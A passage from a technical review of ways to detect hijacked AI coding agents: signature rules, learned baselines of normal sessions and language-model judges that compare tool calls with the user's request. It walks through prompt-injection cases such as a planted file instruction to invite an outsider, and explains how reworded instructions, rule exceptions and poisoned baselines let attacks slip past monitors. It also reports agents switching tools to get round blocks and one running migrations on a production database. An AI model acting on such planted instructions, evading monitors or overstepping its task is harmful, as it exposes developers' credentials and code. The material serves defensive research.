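| Threats | Reverse shells, exfiltration, destructive commands and installs from known malicious hosts |
| MCP servers and skills | Poisoned server settings and planted command files |
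| Persistence | Planted hooks, redirected package sources and similar lasting changes |

Most of the threat rules are signature rules because they describe known attacks. The limit on the working folder is a policy rule, since an agent breaks it by reading even a harmless file outside it. The same engine can run both kinds.

As Grasso acknowledges, Prempti checks only the tool calls and not what a program does once it starts.

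Sysdig's rules work on system calls instead. In March 2026 it added detections for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. *Runtime security for AI coding agents* (Carter, 2026) presents these as an addition to Sysdig's existing rules for reverse shells and other attacks. Hernández and Lo Prete, of Sysdig's threat research team, describe four patterns. One records that someone has installed an agent, which helps with inventory but is not evidence of an attack. The others flag an agent that reads sensitive files, an agent started with its safety checks turned off, and any outside program that opens the agent's settings folder, which holds its login tokens.

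The rules detect the result of an attack rather than the method used to hijack the agent. A prompt injection and a malicious MCP server can both end with the agent opening a file it should not access, so one rule can cover both. A new way of hijacking agents therefore may not require a new rule.

Google Cloud's detectors cover agents that organisations host on its platform, not agents on a developer's laptop. They look for reverse shells, searches for private keys, known malicious programs and cryptocurrency mining, among other things. Two of them use machine-learning models to evaluate Bash and Python code, and Google Cloud says these two detectors are not based on signatures.

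Some of these rules would be a poor fit for coding agents. One flags the launch of a compiler, which may be suspicious in a customer-service agent but is routine in one that builds software. The monitoring process can also take up to a minute to start, and an agent can make many tool calls in that time.

CloneGuard has 240 text patterns in 34 categories, including attempts to override instructions, hidden characters, credential harvesting and poisoned MCP tools. Many of them match prompt injection in what the agent reads, so they may raise an alert before the agent acts. Its developers say the patterns have high precision but low recall on new attacks. They calibrated the false-positive rate on 208,127 agent sessions from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Those sessions probably involve passwords and live services less often than a developer's normal work does.

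### Speed, cost and clear reasons

Most signature rules only compare a few fields or search a string, so they can check every tool call without noticeably slowing the agent. Prempti runs on the developer's machine without administrator rights and does not need to call a language model. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured a much slower system, a group of language models that took a median of 320 seconds to judge a skill from its contents alone. A single call to a small model would be far quicker, but still slower than a string search.

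Alerts from signature rules are also easy to explain, because an analyst can compare the rule's condition with the event that triggered it. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* contrasts Prempti's readable rules with proprietary scoring systems. When a rule runs at a hook, the agent can receive the same explanation. The analyst still has to decide whether the action was an attack, because the explanation covers only why the rule fired.

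Signature rules need no training data, so a team can write one from a single incident or a published description. If researchers identify a host that distributes malicious packages, a team can block it with a rule the same day. A trained detector would normally need labelled examples and a new round of testing. Rules are also predictable, since the same event always gets the same result, and a team can test a change against old logs before deploying it.

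### Why Cisco's scanner missed most attacks

King and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that examines an MCP server before an agent uses it. The scanner checks the server's list of tools, including their descriptions and expected inputs, against ten sets of text patterns. King and colleagues left the scanner's optional language model switched off.

The test covered 1,871 ACE sessions with MCP servers, and an attack took effect in 731 of them. The scanner flagged 116 of these, a recall of 15.9%. It also flagged 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions, or about 186. Only 38% of the flagged sessions contained an effective attack, compared with 39% of all sessions, so the scanner was no better at picking out successful attacks than choosing sessions at random.

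The false-positive rate probably overstates the scanner's errors, because ACE counts a session as harmless if the agent never used the poisoned tool. Flagging a poisoned description would still help someone decide whether to install the server. The low recall is a clearer weakness of the scanner.

Signature rules miss some attacks because the wording has changed. One of Cisco's rules matches exact phrases that attackers use in tool descriptions to push an agent into taking extra steps. King and colleagues wrote descriptions that applied the same pressure in different words, and the rule did not match them. Cisco could add those words, but there are countless ways to phrase an instruction in English. Rules for system calls are less exposed to this problem because an operating system offers only a few ways to open a file.

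Other misses occurred because the malicious change was not in the text the scanner read. Of the 82 malicious modifications in the test, 52 left the server's tool list unchanged and altered its behavior instead, for example by making it read a credential file during a legitimate request or put instructions in its replies. The scanner received identical text from the clean and tampered servers, so it had to give both the same verdict, however good its patterns were. Some of the 116 detections may also have been accidental, triggered by text that was already in the original server.

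XGBoost, the conventional classifier from the ACE experiment, caught 92.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.8% when it had both application and kernel evidence. But it had trained on similar attacks and could examine the finished session, whereas the scanner had only the tool list. The comparison therefore shows more about the value of that extra evidence than about whether learned detectors are better than rules.

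### Broader patterns catch more harmless work

Rules with higher recall tend to produce more false positives. Truong-Le and colleagues tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. A skill contains instructions and scripts, so the scanners had much more to examine than they would in a tool list.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, out of 80 | Benign skills flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
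| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, with public rule collections | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |

YARA, a general tool for matching patterns in files, found 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 82% of the benign ones. It raised an average of 106 alerts for each benign skill and 60 for each malicious one, so counting matches would not have helped. Useful skills download packages, read access keys and contact outside services, which are the operations the patterns look for.

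The false alarm figures may be slightly too high. Two thirds of the benign skills in the full collection came from a public list without an independent security check, so a few of them could be harmful. Such skills are unlikely to account for 49 false alarms out of 60.

Falco's default rules produced even more false alarms in the ACE experiment. King and colleagues rewrote whichever of the roughly 100 rules could work with their recordings, but did not tune them for agents. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or not, so recall and the false-positive rate were both 100%. Scoring each session by the number of different rules that fired gave an AUROC of 0.565, only slightly better than guessing.

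The results for individual rules show what went wrong:

| What the rule detects | Harmless sessions | Attack sessions |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted program reading a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| The creation of a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| An untrusted program starting a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| A connection to a non-standard port | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| A connection to an address reserved for testing | 0% | 2.7% |

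Falco's default rules are written for servers. A web server may do the same few things for months, so if it suddenly starts a shell, an intruder is a likely explanation. But Claude Code routinely starts shells to run commands and writes hidden temporary files. It also opens system files, such as the list of user accounts, while loading its software libraries. The rules fired on these routine actions by the harness, before the agent had made any choice worth examining.

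This test used untuned rules, and King and colleagues' rewritten versions may not behave exactly like the originals. According to Falco's documentation, several of its rules need adjusting to the environment before they are useful. A team would certainly switch off or restrict the first three rules in the table, but the remaining two would be of little use. The port rule catches 13.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.6%, and the rule for test addresses works only because ACE used such addresses for its simulated attackers. The team would therefore also have to write new rules for agents.

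### What agents set off on customers' machines

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security software vendor Sophos, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It analyses seven days of alerts in June 2026 from customers' Windows computers, covering activity by coding agents and the programs they had started, and counts the machines on which rules fired. Rules against credential access made up 56.2% of the hits that led to a block, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs made up another 28.8%.

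Much of the credential activity involved browsers. In one case, Claude Code was using a skill for operating a web browser. The skill called PowerShell, the Windows command language, to decrypt protected browser data, and Sophos blocked it. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, because the agent was only automating a browser session. It still thinks the rule should have fired, since thieves decrypt browser credentials the same way.

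In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website. It used a Windows certificate management tool that can also fetch files, and that attackers often misuse to do so. Sophos blocked the download. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a different Windows tool, and a separate rule blocked that too. Human intruders also change tools when blocked, and Sophos notes that this used to distinguish them from simple malicious scripts. It no longer does when harmless agents behave the same way.

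The percentages show only how the blocks were divided between types of rule. Sophos doesn't report a rate per session or the number of machines affected, so the figures can't show how often an agent sets off an alert. It also doesn't report what share of the blocks stopped something harmful. Sophos has a commercial interest in presenting the blocks as a sign that its product works properly, although it also says that the shift in what triggers its rules "is not large yet".

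A case from Elastic, another security company, shows that a single alert can be hard to judge. In July 2026, shells running under a Claude Code session on a Mac sent a password to a web address run by a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. They then collected spending figures from that address, opened another tunnel and installed a background task to keep the access working after a restart. Several rules fired on different steps, but none covered the whole sequence. Elastic concluded that the evidence could mean a developer managing a private dashboard or something more serious.

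### Tuning and the price of exceptions

Security teams expect to tune their rules. Prempti has a monitor mode that records what each rule would have done without blocking anything. A team can run it for a few sessions, see what its agents normally access and adjust the rules before enforcing them. Sophos has already changed a rule that was more than five years old. The rule detected a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands, but agents have started to write ordinary commands in a similar way.

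Each exception to a rule also gives an attacker a way to avoid detection. Falco has a rule that detects changes to shell startup files, where an intruder can hide a command to run again later. The rule ignores changes made by shells themselves because those changes cause too many false alarms, and Falco's documentation warns that this may lead to missed detections. This gap matters more for coding agents because they do much of their work through shells.

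An exception for everything that a trusted agent started would hide the attacks that the team most wants to find, because a hijacked agent is still the same program with the same name. This is a serious drawback even though the exception would remove most of the false alarms. Elastic advises teams not to close serious alerts just because Claude Code or Cursor, another coding agent, appears among the parent processes.

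Narrower exceptions are safer, but they can still let an attack go undetected. One of the commands Elastic examined prints Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store. Claude Code runs this command in normal use, although it looks like theft. Even an exception for that exact command would let a hijacked agent read the token without an alert.

The risk of exempting an action from a rule depends on what that action would give an attacker. Letting agents read the list of user accounts reveals little, because modern systems keep the passwords elsewhere, but letting them decrypt browser credentials could expose every account the developer uses. It therefore makes sense to judge an exception by the harm it could hide as well as by the number of alerts it removes. Sophos similarly would tune some rules for known agents but keep others active because the activity they detect is risky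 whoever starts it.

A team can also keep a noisy rule without letting it decide anything alone. Truong-Le and colleagues did this with a collection of 58,674 rules. They passed the matches as supporting evidence to a group of language models, which made the final decision. The models also received the skill's contents and, in some tests, a record of an agent using the skill in a sandbox.

| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills caught, out of 80 | Benign skills flagged, out of 60 |
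|---|---|---|
| Skill contents | 54 | 21 |
| Skill contents and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Skill contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Adding only the rule matches made the models much less likely to flag a skill, and they missed almost two thirds of the malicious ones. When the models also had the sandbox record, the rule matches helped them catch five more malicious skills with no additional false alarms, though a difference of five in 80 could be partly luck. Each sandbox run could last up to five minutes, which is acceptable for checking a skill before installing it but far too slow for a hook that must approve every tool call.

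## Learned baselines of normal sessions

Someone has to know about an attack before they can write a signature rule for it. A learned baseline needs only records of normal sessions, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it can also flag a harmless session just because it is unlike the recorded ones.

### From recorded sessions to an alert

A team first chooses the unit to score, such as one tool call, a short run of calls or a whole session. Scoring a short unit allows an early alert but provides little context. Scoring a whole session provides more context, but a brief theft can go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary actions.

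Next, the team turns each unit into a form that a program can compare, either by keeping the actions in order, as in "read, edit, test", or by computing features, which are numbers that describe the unit. In the ACE experiment, King and colleagues used 57 features from the system calls, such as how many programs the agent started, and 29 from the conversation and tool lists. Features leave out most of the detail. For instance, a count of outside addresses is the same whether one of them belongs to a package site or an attacker.

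The program then learns what is normal from past sessions. It may store every short sequence that occurred, or estimate how often each value of a feature occurs. It scores a new session by its distance from normal, for example the share of the session's sequences that are missing from the baseline.

Finally, the team sets a threshold. It can score normal sessions that it didn't use for learning and choose one that only a tolerable share of them exceed. If none of 300 such sessions exceeds the threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a false alarm.

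Setting a threshold is also hard because harmless and hostile sessions overlap. This table compares the two groups in ACE at the median and at the values that 90% and 99% of sessions stay within:

| Feature | Median, harmless | Median, attack | 90%, harmless | 90%, attack | 99%, harmless | 99%, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs started | 7 | 7 | 24 | 26 | 63 | 23,453 |
| Connection attempts | 29 | 31 | 51 | 67 | 259 | 93,907 |
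| Different outside addresses | 11 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 40 | 41 |
| Different temporary files | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 37 | 29,961 |

Flagging every session that contacted more than 13 outside addresses would catch at most half of the attacks and wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless sessions. The huge values in the last column probably come from attacks that exhaust the machine's resources, which are easy to detect by counting. For most other attacks, a detector has to combine many features.

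### An example with windows of three actions

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by which system calls it makes close together. This definition stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and it detected several common intrusions through a mail program and a printing program. The 1996 version stored pairs of calls, while later versions stored short sequences.

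The same method works on an agent's actions. Suppose the baseline comes from one normal session: read, edit, test, read, edit, test, commit. Sliding a window of three actions along it gives five windows, four of them different:

- read, edit, test (twice)
- edit, test, read
- test, read, edit
- edit, test, commit

Three new sessions then arrive:

| New session | What happened | Windows missing from the baseline |
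|---|---|---|
| read, edit, test, open secret, connect | The agent stole a password | 2 of 3 |
| read, edit, test, build, deploy | The team released its software for the first time | 2 of 3 |
| read, edit, test, commit | The edit added a backdoor | 0 of 2 |

The theft and the release have the same score, so any threshold that catches the theft also flags the release. The backdoor scores zero, so no threshold catches it. Both errors occur because the baseline measures how unusual a session is, not whether it is malicious.

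With more data, the baseline would include "test, build, deploy" after a few releases and the false alarms would stop, but the backdoor would still look normal. Recording actions in more detail, such as "edit login code" instead of "edit", might reveal it, but harmless sessions would then contain more new windows too. Going from 10 kinds of action to 50 raises the number of possible three-action windows from 1,000 to 125,000, and no team records enough sessions to see all the harmless ones.

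The same theft would be harder to detect in a longer session if the detector used an average score. If it came at the end of a session with 300 windows, less than 1% of them would be new. A detector can instead score the most unusual stretch of a session, but then a long harmless session is more likely to be flagged because it is more likely to contain one odd stretch.

Critics of the original method complained that it raised too many false alarms and that attackers could imitate normal sequences. The release and the backdoor are examples of these two problems.

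King and colleagues tested a more recent version of the idea on ACE. They trained a neural network on the system calls of harmless sessions only, so that unexpected calls would raise a session's score. The network's average AUROC across the attack families was 0.517, barely better than guessing. King and colleagues point out that earlier work on such networks dealt with server programs that run for days, whereas agent sessions are short and varied.

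The lack of attack examples in training is probably not the main reason for the poor result. Three other networks, given the same stream of calls but trained with labelled attacks, reached only 0.553 to 0.578. A network given a summary of each session, mostly counts, reached 0.836. The summary also listed the laboratory's made-up addresses, which may have helped. Still, counts seem to be more useful for detecting attacks in ACE than the order of individual system calls.

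### TraceAegis and agents with a fixed workflow

Baselines work better when the agent has a narrow job. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) built baselines from the normal tool calls of two agents. One refers patients to hospital departments based on their symptoms, and the other files purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

Even these agents vary the order of their calls. An agent may refer a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. TraceAegis therefore sorts the tools into levels, based on the order in which normal sessions use them, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each session into short chains that run down the levels. One chain might consist of looking up the symptoms, analysing the description and consulting orthopaedics, while the other ends with psychiatry instead.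 Both orders of referral produce the same two chains, so neither looks unusual.

A language model then summarises when each chain normally occurs, for example that knee pain and arm pain lead to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unknown chain. If all the chains are known, it checks whether they fit the circumstances. A session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

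Liu and colleagues recorded 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each agent. Half the abnormal sessions had a new sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with altered content. The researchers compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the sessions without a baseline. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models in the test:

| Agent | Method | Precision | Recall |
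|---|---|---|---|
| Patient referral | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 94.0% | 77.7% |
| Patient referral | DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 95.0% | 75.7% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 93.0% | 93.3% |

The baseline helped most with familiar sequences. In the patient-referral test, DeepSeek-V3 caught 113 of those 150 sessions on its own and 148 with TraceAegis. Removing the levels cut precision on patient referrals from 96.7% to 65.0%, because the summaries mixed up visits to different departments. TraceAegis also did much worse with a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, catching only 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing sessions.

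The published figures are consistent with a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions, with a false-positive rate of about 3% for patient referrals and 7% for purchasing. If only 2% of sessions were abnormal, precision would drop to about 37% for referrals and 21% for purchasing.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, which is closer to a coding agent. When an internal team attacked the agent, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sequence anomalies. In one attack, hidden text in a project's configuration file made the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. The changed order was easy to recognise as abnormal because the agent always works through the same five stages.

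A general coding agent has no such order, since it may read, test and edit in almost any sequence, depending on the bug. If the baseline covers most of these sequences, the check on order will catch very little, but if it covers only some, many harmless sessions will contain sequences the baseline lacks.

### Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

A true anomaly detector learns only from normal sessions, but people often use "anomaly detection" to describe classifiers too. A classifier learns from sessions labelled as harmless or as attacks, and looks for features that separate the two groups. It needs examples of attacks, which few organisations have, and its test results mainly apply to attacks that resemble those examples.

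*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares classifiers on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks. The attacks changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Some classifiers received only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths. Others received the content of the calls, which a small language model had converted into numbers that were similar for texts with similar meanings.

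Zavrak also compared two ways of dividing the sessions between training and testing. Dividing them at random puts sessions of the same task on both sides, while the stricter method keeps each task on one side only. One neural network had these AUROCs:

| Features | Random division | No shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Most of the apparent success at detecting attacks from metadata came from recognising tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn which sets of tools went with attacks in training and do well when tested on the same tasks. A security team could easily overestimate a detector in this way by testing it on the projects that supplied its training data.

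The content of the calls mattered more than the type of classifier. XGBoost, the conventional classifier from the ACE experiment, scored 0.975 on new tasks, with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. The best neural network that also modelled the links between calls scored 0.917. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no classifier scored above 0.784.

Small changes were hard to detect. One of the neural networks caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both the inputs and the outputs of a tool, but only 36.8% (21 of 57) of those that altered just the inputs. An input-only attack might replace a single file path, which hardly changes the text. Such attacks resemble the backdoor in the window example, where the session as a whole looks normal.

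The high scores may also reflect differences in writing style between language models. The harmless sessions came from eight models, but all the attacked ones came from a single model, so a classifier could gain an advantage by recognising that model's style. Zavrak found no sign of this in the metadata but couldn't rule it out for the content.

Zavrak also tested whether it helps to train a neural network on harmless sessions before training it on labelled sessions. The extra stage didn't reliably help, and with a tenth of the labels, the AUROC was 0.686 with it and 0.800 without it. This suggests that knowledge of normal sessions is a poor substitute for examples of attacks, although the experiment didn't test a baseline on its own.

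In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), a model labelled 10 of 15 harmless workflows as attacks, a false-positive rate of 66.7% that Zavrak cites in reviewing earlier work. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. One of the ten workflows copied a repository, ran its tests, built the software and deployed it to a test server, which the model classified as an attempt to gain extra privileges. The model detected only 9 of 15 malicious workflows, so it labelled harmless workflows as attacks more often than malicious ones.

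The paper attributes this result to the training data. Most of the 80,851 examples were attacks, so the model learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. The 66.7% figure is therefore weak evidence against learned baselines, because this model never learned what normal work looks like. It is better evidence that a classifier needs many harmless examples, including ones that look like attacks.

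### New attacks and a new harness in ACE

The main trained detectors in ACE are also classifiers. With both kinds of evidence, XGBoost still scored 0.850 on attack families missing from the training data, and TabPFN, a neural network designed for tables of numbers, scored 0.874 on them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.922 on the same families with kernel evidence alone, though the laboratory's made-up addresses helped it.

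These results show that a classifier can recognise some attacks of a kind absent from its training data, which is the usual reason for wanting anomaly detection. The attacks may not have been entirely new, however, because different families of attack can share steps such as running a command or contacting a server.

ACE also contains far more attacks than a security team would see in practice, so the detectors had over a thousand examples to learn from. XGBoost caught 97.0% of familiar attacks through tampered MCP servers when King and colleagues capped the false-positive rate at 10%, 93.6% at 5% and 86.2% at 1%.

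The researchers then replaced the agent. They recorded 592 sessions with Devstral 2, a model from the French company Mistral, in a small harness that they had written themselves. The detectors had learned from Claude Code sessions with the same families of attack, so only the agent was new. These are the AUROCs for two of the five families and the average of all five:

| Detector | Command injection | Credential theft | Average |
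|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, both kinds of evidence | 0.941 | 0.718 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, kernel evidence | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.849 |
| TabPFN, both kinds of evidence | 0.487 | 0.418 | 0.662 |

XGBoost and Llama kept good averages but were much weaker on credential theft, one of the attacks a team would most want to catch. TabPFN did worse than guessing on both families in the table.

King and colleagues traced TabPFN's failure to one feature, the number of different temporary files. Claude Code creates such files in every session, so TabPFN's training data contained no zero counts. The new harness keeps tool results in memory instead. This design, rather than any attack, made the count zero in 57% of its sessions. XGBoost could ignore the feature, but TabPFN uses all the features together, so the unfamiliar value distorted its scores.

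### When the baseline no longer fits

An update to an agent could have the same effect as King and colleagues' change of harness. A new version might store its files differently, start more programs or use a new tool, and a baseline of the old version would flag harmless sessions everywhere at once. A team can keep a separate baseline for each version and run a set of standard tasks after every update to check whether the scores have changed. But collecting enough sessions for a new baseline takes time, and coding agents change often.

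Varied work makes a baseline less sensitive. A connection to an unfamiliar server is unusual for an agent that only repairs tests. When the same baseline also covers developers who deploy software and try out new services, such connections become normal, and one used to steal data stands out less. Separate baselines for each team or type of task would be more sensitive, but each would have fewer sessions to learn from.

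Attacks can also get into the baseline. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising as many of a program's normal functions as possible and by recording the program while people used it. Deliberate exercise gives clean data but misses habits the testers did not think of. Recording real use captures those habits, along with any attack that happens at the time.

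In the window example, a single theft in the training data would add "edit, test, open secret" and "test, open secret, connect" to the baseline. The next identical theft would score zero. The team could require a window to appear in several sessions before it counts as normal. That would keep a single attack out of the baseline, but it would also delay accepting rare legitimate work, such as the first few releases.

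TraceAegis is exposed to this problem because new sessions can add relations between tools but can never remove those it has already learned. If an attack gets into the training data, TraceAegis will keep accepting the order of its calls until someone rebuilds the baseline from clean sessions. It would also keep accepting outdated workflows.

A baseline of single sessions can also miss harm that builds up over several. One session might copy a password into a project file and a later one might leak it by publishing the project, yet each could stay below the threshold. ACE does not cover such attacks, because King and colleagues scored every session separately. A detector could instead score everything an agent does in a week, but the alert would often come after the damage, and a week of work contains more harmless but unusual actions.

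### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Network security researchers faced many of these difficulties before coding agents existed. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks without having seen any.

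The ACE results partly support this. XGBoost did clearly worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, and the network trained only on harmless sessions did little better than chance. But that network's features were also poor, and TraceAegis shows that a baseline of normal sessions can work well for agents with a fixed workflow.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that detection errors have serious consequences. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive. The detectors described here have this problem too, because false-positive rates of 3% to 7% are far too high when attacks are rare.

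Their objections also included the gap between "unusual" and "harmful", which they called the semantic gap. An analyst who sees a high score for a session still has to find out what happened and whether it matters. TraceAegis narrows the gap because it can identify the unknown chain or the circumstances that did not fit, which gives the analyst much more information than an XGBoost score does.

Sommer and Paxson also argued that network traffic is too diverse for a stable idea of normal, and that detectors are hard to evaluate. Both points apply to coding agents, whose work changes from task to task. The AUROC of Zavrak's metadata classifier fell by 0.258 when the test data shared no tasks with the training data.

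Tool calls have one advantage over network traffic, because they contain readable text about what the agent is doing. In Zavrak's study, adding this text raised the AUROC of the best neural network from 0.640 to 0.917. Sommer and Paxson's pessimism may therefore be too strong for detectors that read this text. However, none of these studies tested a baseline on a development team's everyday work, so they don't show how large the advantage would be in practice.

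Sommer and Paxson claimed that machine learning was much harder to apply to detection than to other problems, not that it was useless there. According to a summary from a Stanford University course, their advice includes narrowing the system's scope and preferring classification to the search for outliers. An agent that only updates software libraries on a build server would be a good candidate for a learned baseline, since it repeats the same few steps and contacts the same few servers. A baseline would be much harder to learn for a developer's general-purpose agent.

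## Checking actions against the user's request

A learned baseline doesn't help much in judging whether an agent should invite a new collaborator to a code repository, because agents rarely do this and the action looks unusual whether or not it is legitimate. The invitation is what the developer wanted if they typed "give Maya access to the project", but the same tool call lets a stranger into the repository if the developer only asked the agent to upload some files and the agent found the instruction to invite someone in one of them.

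The second form of anomaly detection separates these cases by comparing the action with the user's request. It needs no record of normal sessions, so it can work the first time a developer uses an agent. But it depends on how well the second language model, called the judge here, interprets the request.

### From the request to a verdict

The check has three steps:

1. The harness collects the user's messages, the agent's actions so far and the tool call it wants to make next. Ideally it also records where each instruction came from, such as the user, a file or a web page.
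2. The judge decides whether the action follows from the request.
3. The harness lets the action run, blocks it or asks the user.

A request can imply actions the user did not mention. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test also expects it to open files and rerun the test. The judge has to accept such steps and reject those the task does not need.

The source of an instruction is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether an action serves the user's request. A project's README file may contain an instruction to run a setup script before the tests, and following it serves the request even though it comes from a file. An overeager agent may also act without any outside instruction. For example, one in Anthropic's incident log tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live production database.

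### HARDE and the unwanted invitation

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the TraceAegis researchers) describes a three-part harness built around this kind of check. The trigger screens each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the judge. The judge, which the paper calls the monitor, sees the user's request, the session so far and the proposed call. It returns a decision, a suspicion score from 0 to 100, a short reason and, if it rejects the call, advice for the agent. The feedback part controls what the agent is told after a call is blocked.

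The judge's instructions say that reading information is not suspicious in itself. They list warning signs that include side effects the user did not intend, external actions the request does not support, expanding the task, deception and suspicious retries.

In one test, the user had added files to a folder and asked the agent to upload them to GitHub. One file contained mathematical formulas and a planted instruction to invite an outsider as a collaborator. When the agent proposed the invitation, the judge gave it a suspicion score of 95, above the blocking threshold of 75, because the instruction came from the file, not the user. The harness blocked the call and told the agent to continue with the upload. The agent then restored a clean copy of the tampered file and finished the job.

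### Attacks prevented and tasks completed

Liu and colleagues tested HARDE on three collections of attacks. AgentDyn hides instructions in the results of tool calls, as in the invitation case. SHADE-Arena gives the agent a covert second task in its standing instructions, which the judge does not see. The cases from Agent-SafetyBench put misleading or malicious information in the agent's surroundings. These are the results when DeepSeek-V4-Flash served as both agent and judge:

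| Collection | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks prevented | Task completed and attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 92.5% | 86.9% | 81.6% |
| AgentDyn | HARDE | 93.7% | 98.4% | 93.5% |
| SHADE-Arena | None | 41.9% | 38.7% | 16.1% |
| SHADE-Arena | HARDE | 50.0% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | None | 86.3% | 69.5% | 62.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | HARDE | 84.7% | 87.3% | 76.4% |

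Many attacks fail even without a defence, so the share of attacks prevented does not measure the judge's recall. In AgentDyn, HARDE reduced the share of successful attacks from 13.1% to 1.6%. The SHADE-Arena figures look more impressive but are much less certain, because SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases and HARDE used three of them for tuning. Each of the remaining 14 cases changes the result by about seven percentage points.

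The tuning also makes the test easier than real use. Before each test, Claude Opus 4.7 revised HARDE's three parts over several rounds, using a sample of cases from the same collection as the test cases. These revisions fitted HARDE to the general kind of attack it would face, though not to the particular cases.

Results with a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, show why task completion matters. When an untuned version checked every step, it prevented all the AgentDyn attacks, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the model's shorter context window and its difficulty judging long sessions. After tuning, HARDE still prevented every attack, and the agent completed 94.7% of its tasks. The tuned version relied more on simple distinctions, such as whether a tool call reads or changes something, and less on the judge's reasoning.

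In SHADE-Arena, removing feedback cut the share of completed tasks from 50.0% to 23.1%, because agents had less guidance on how to continue after a block.

HARDE prevented the smallest share of attacks in Agent-SafetyBench. Some of those attacks make the agent repeat false information to the user without taking any harmful action, so a judge has no tool call to block.

### Following a request through to its effects

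*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, a system that combines the agent's messages and tool calls with the operating system's record of processes, files and network connections, so that the judge can see what a program does after a tool call starts it.

AScope links these events into a graph that shows which events led to others. A language model marks sensitive items such as passwords, and AScope gives each event a risk score based on the data involved, the type of operation and whether the destination is trusted. It then sends the highest-scoring chains of events to a judge.

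The judge compares each chain with a statement of what the user approved, including the goals, the resources the agent may use and any explicit limits. AScope normally derives this statement from the user's first request and the agent's plan. The judge also checks whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination and whether any step gained privileges it should not have.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a phishing attack. An outside email contains a planted instruction, one agent looks up staff addresses in a database, and another sends messages to them. Each step could be normal office work, but the chain shows that the email caused all of them.

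In ten staged attacks, AScope correctly identified 55 of the 72 agents, processes, files and other items involved (76.4% recall), with two false identifications (96.5% precision). A language model that read the raw logs under the same detection policy had 20.8% recall and 23.1% precision. AScope recovered only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths. These figures measure how well it reconstructs an attack. Because all ten scenarios contained attacks, they provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

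A larger test used 645 recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. The attack had succeeded in 288 of them. The sessions included no operating-system records, so AScope had only the agent's messages and tool calls, as did Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck. Both monitors used the same language model.

| Detector | Successful attacks caught | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
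| AlignmentCheck | 284 of 288 (98.6%) | 35 of 357 (9.8%) |
| AScope | 284 of 288 (98.6%) | 81 of 357 (22.7%) |

AScope's extra machinery brought no benefit here and more than doubled the false alarms. However, the 357 other sessions also contained planted instructions, although the attack had failed. An alert about such a session might still interest a security team, and neither false-positive rate can be applied to sessions without an attack.

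### Language-model judges in ACE

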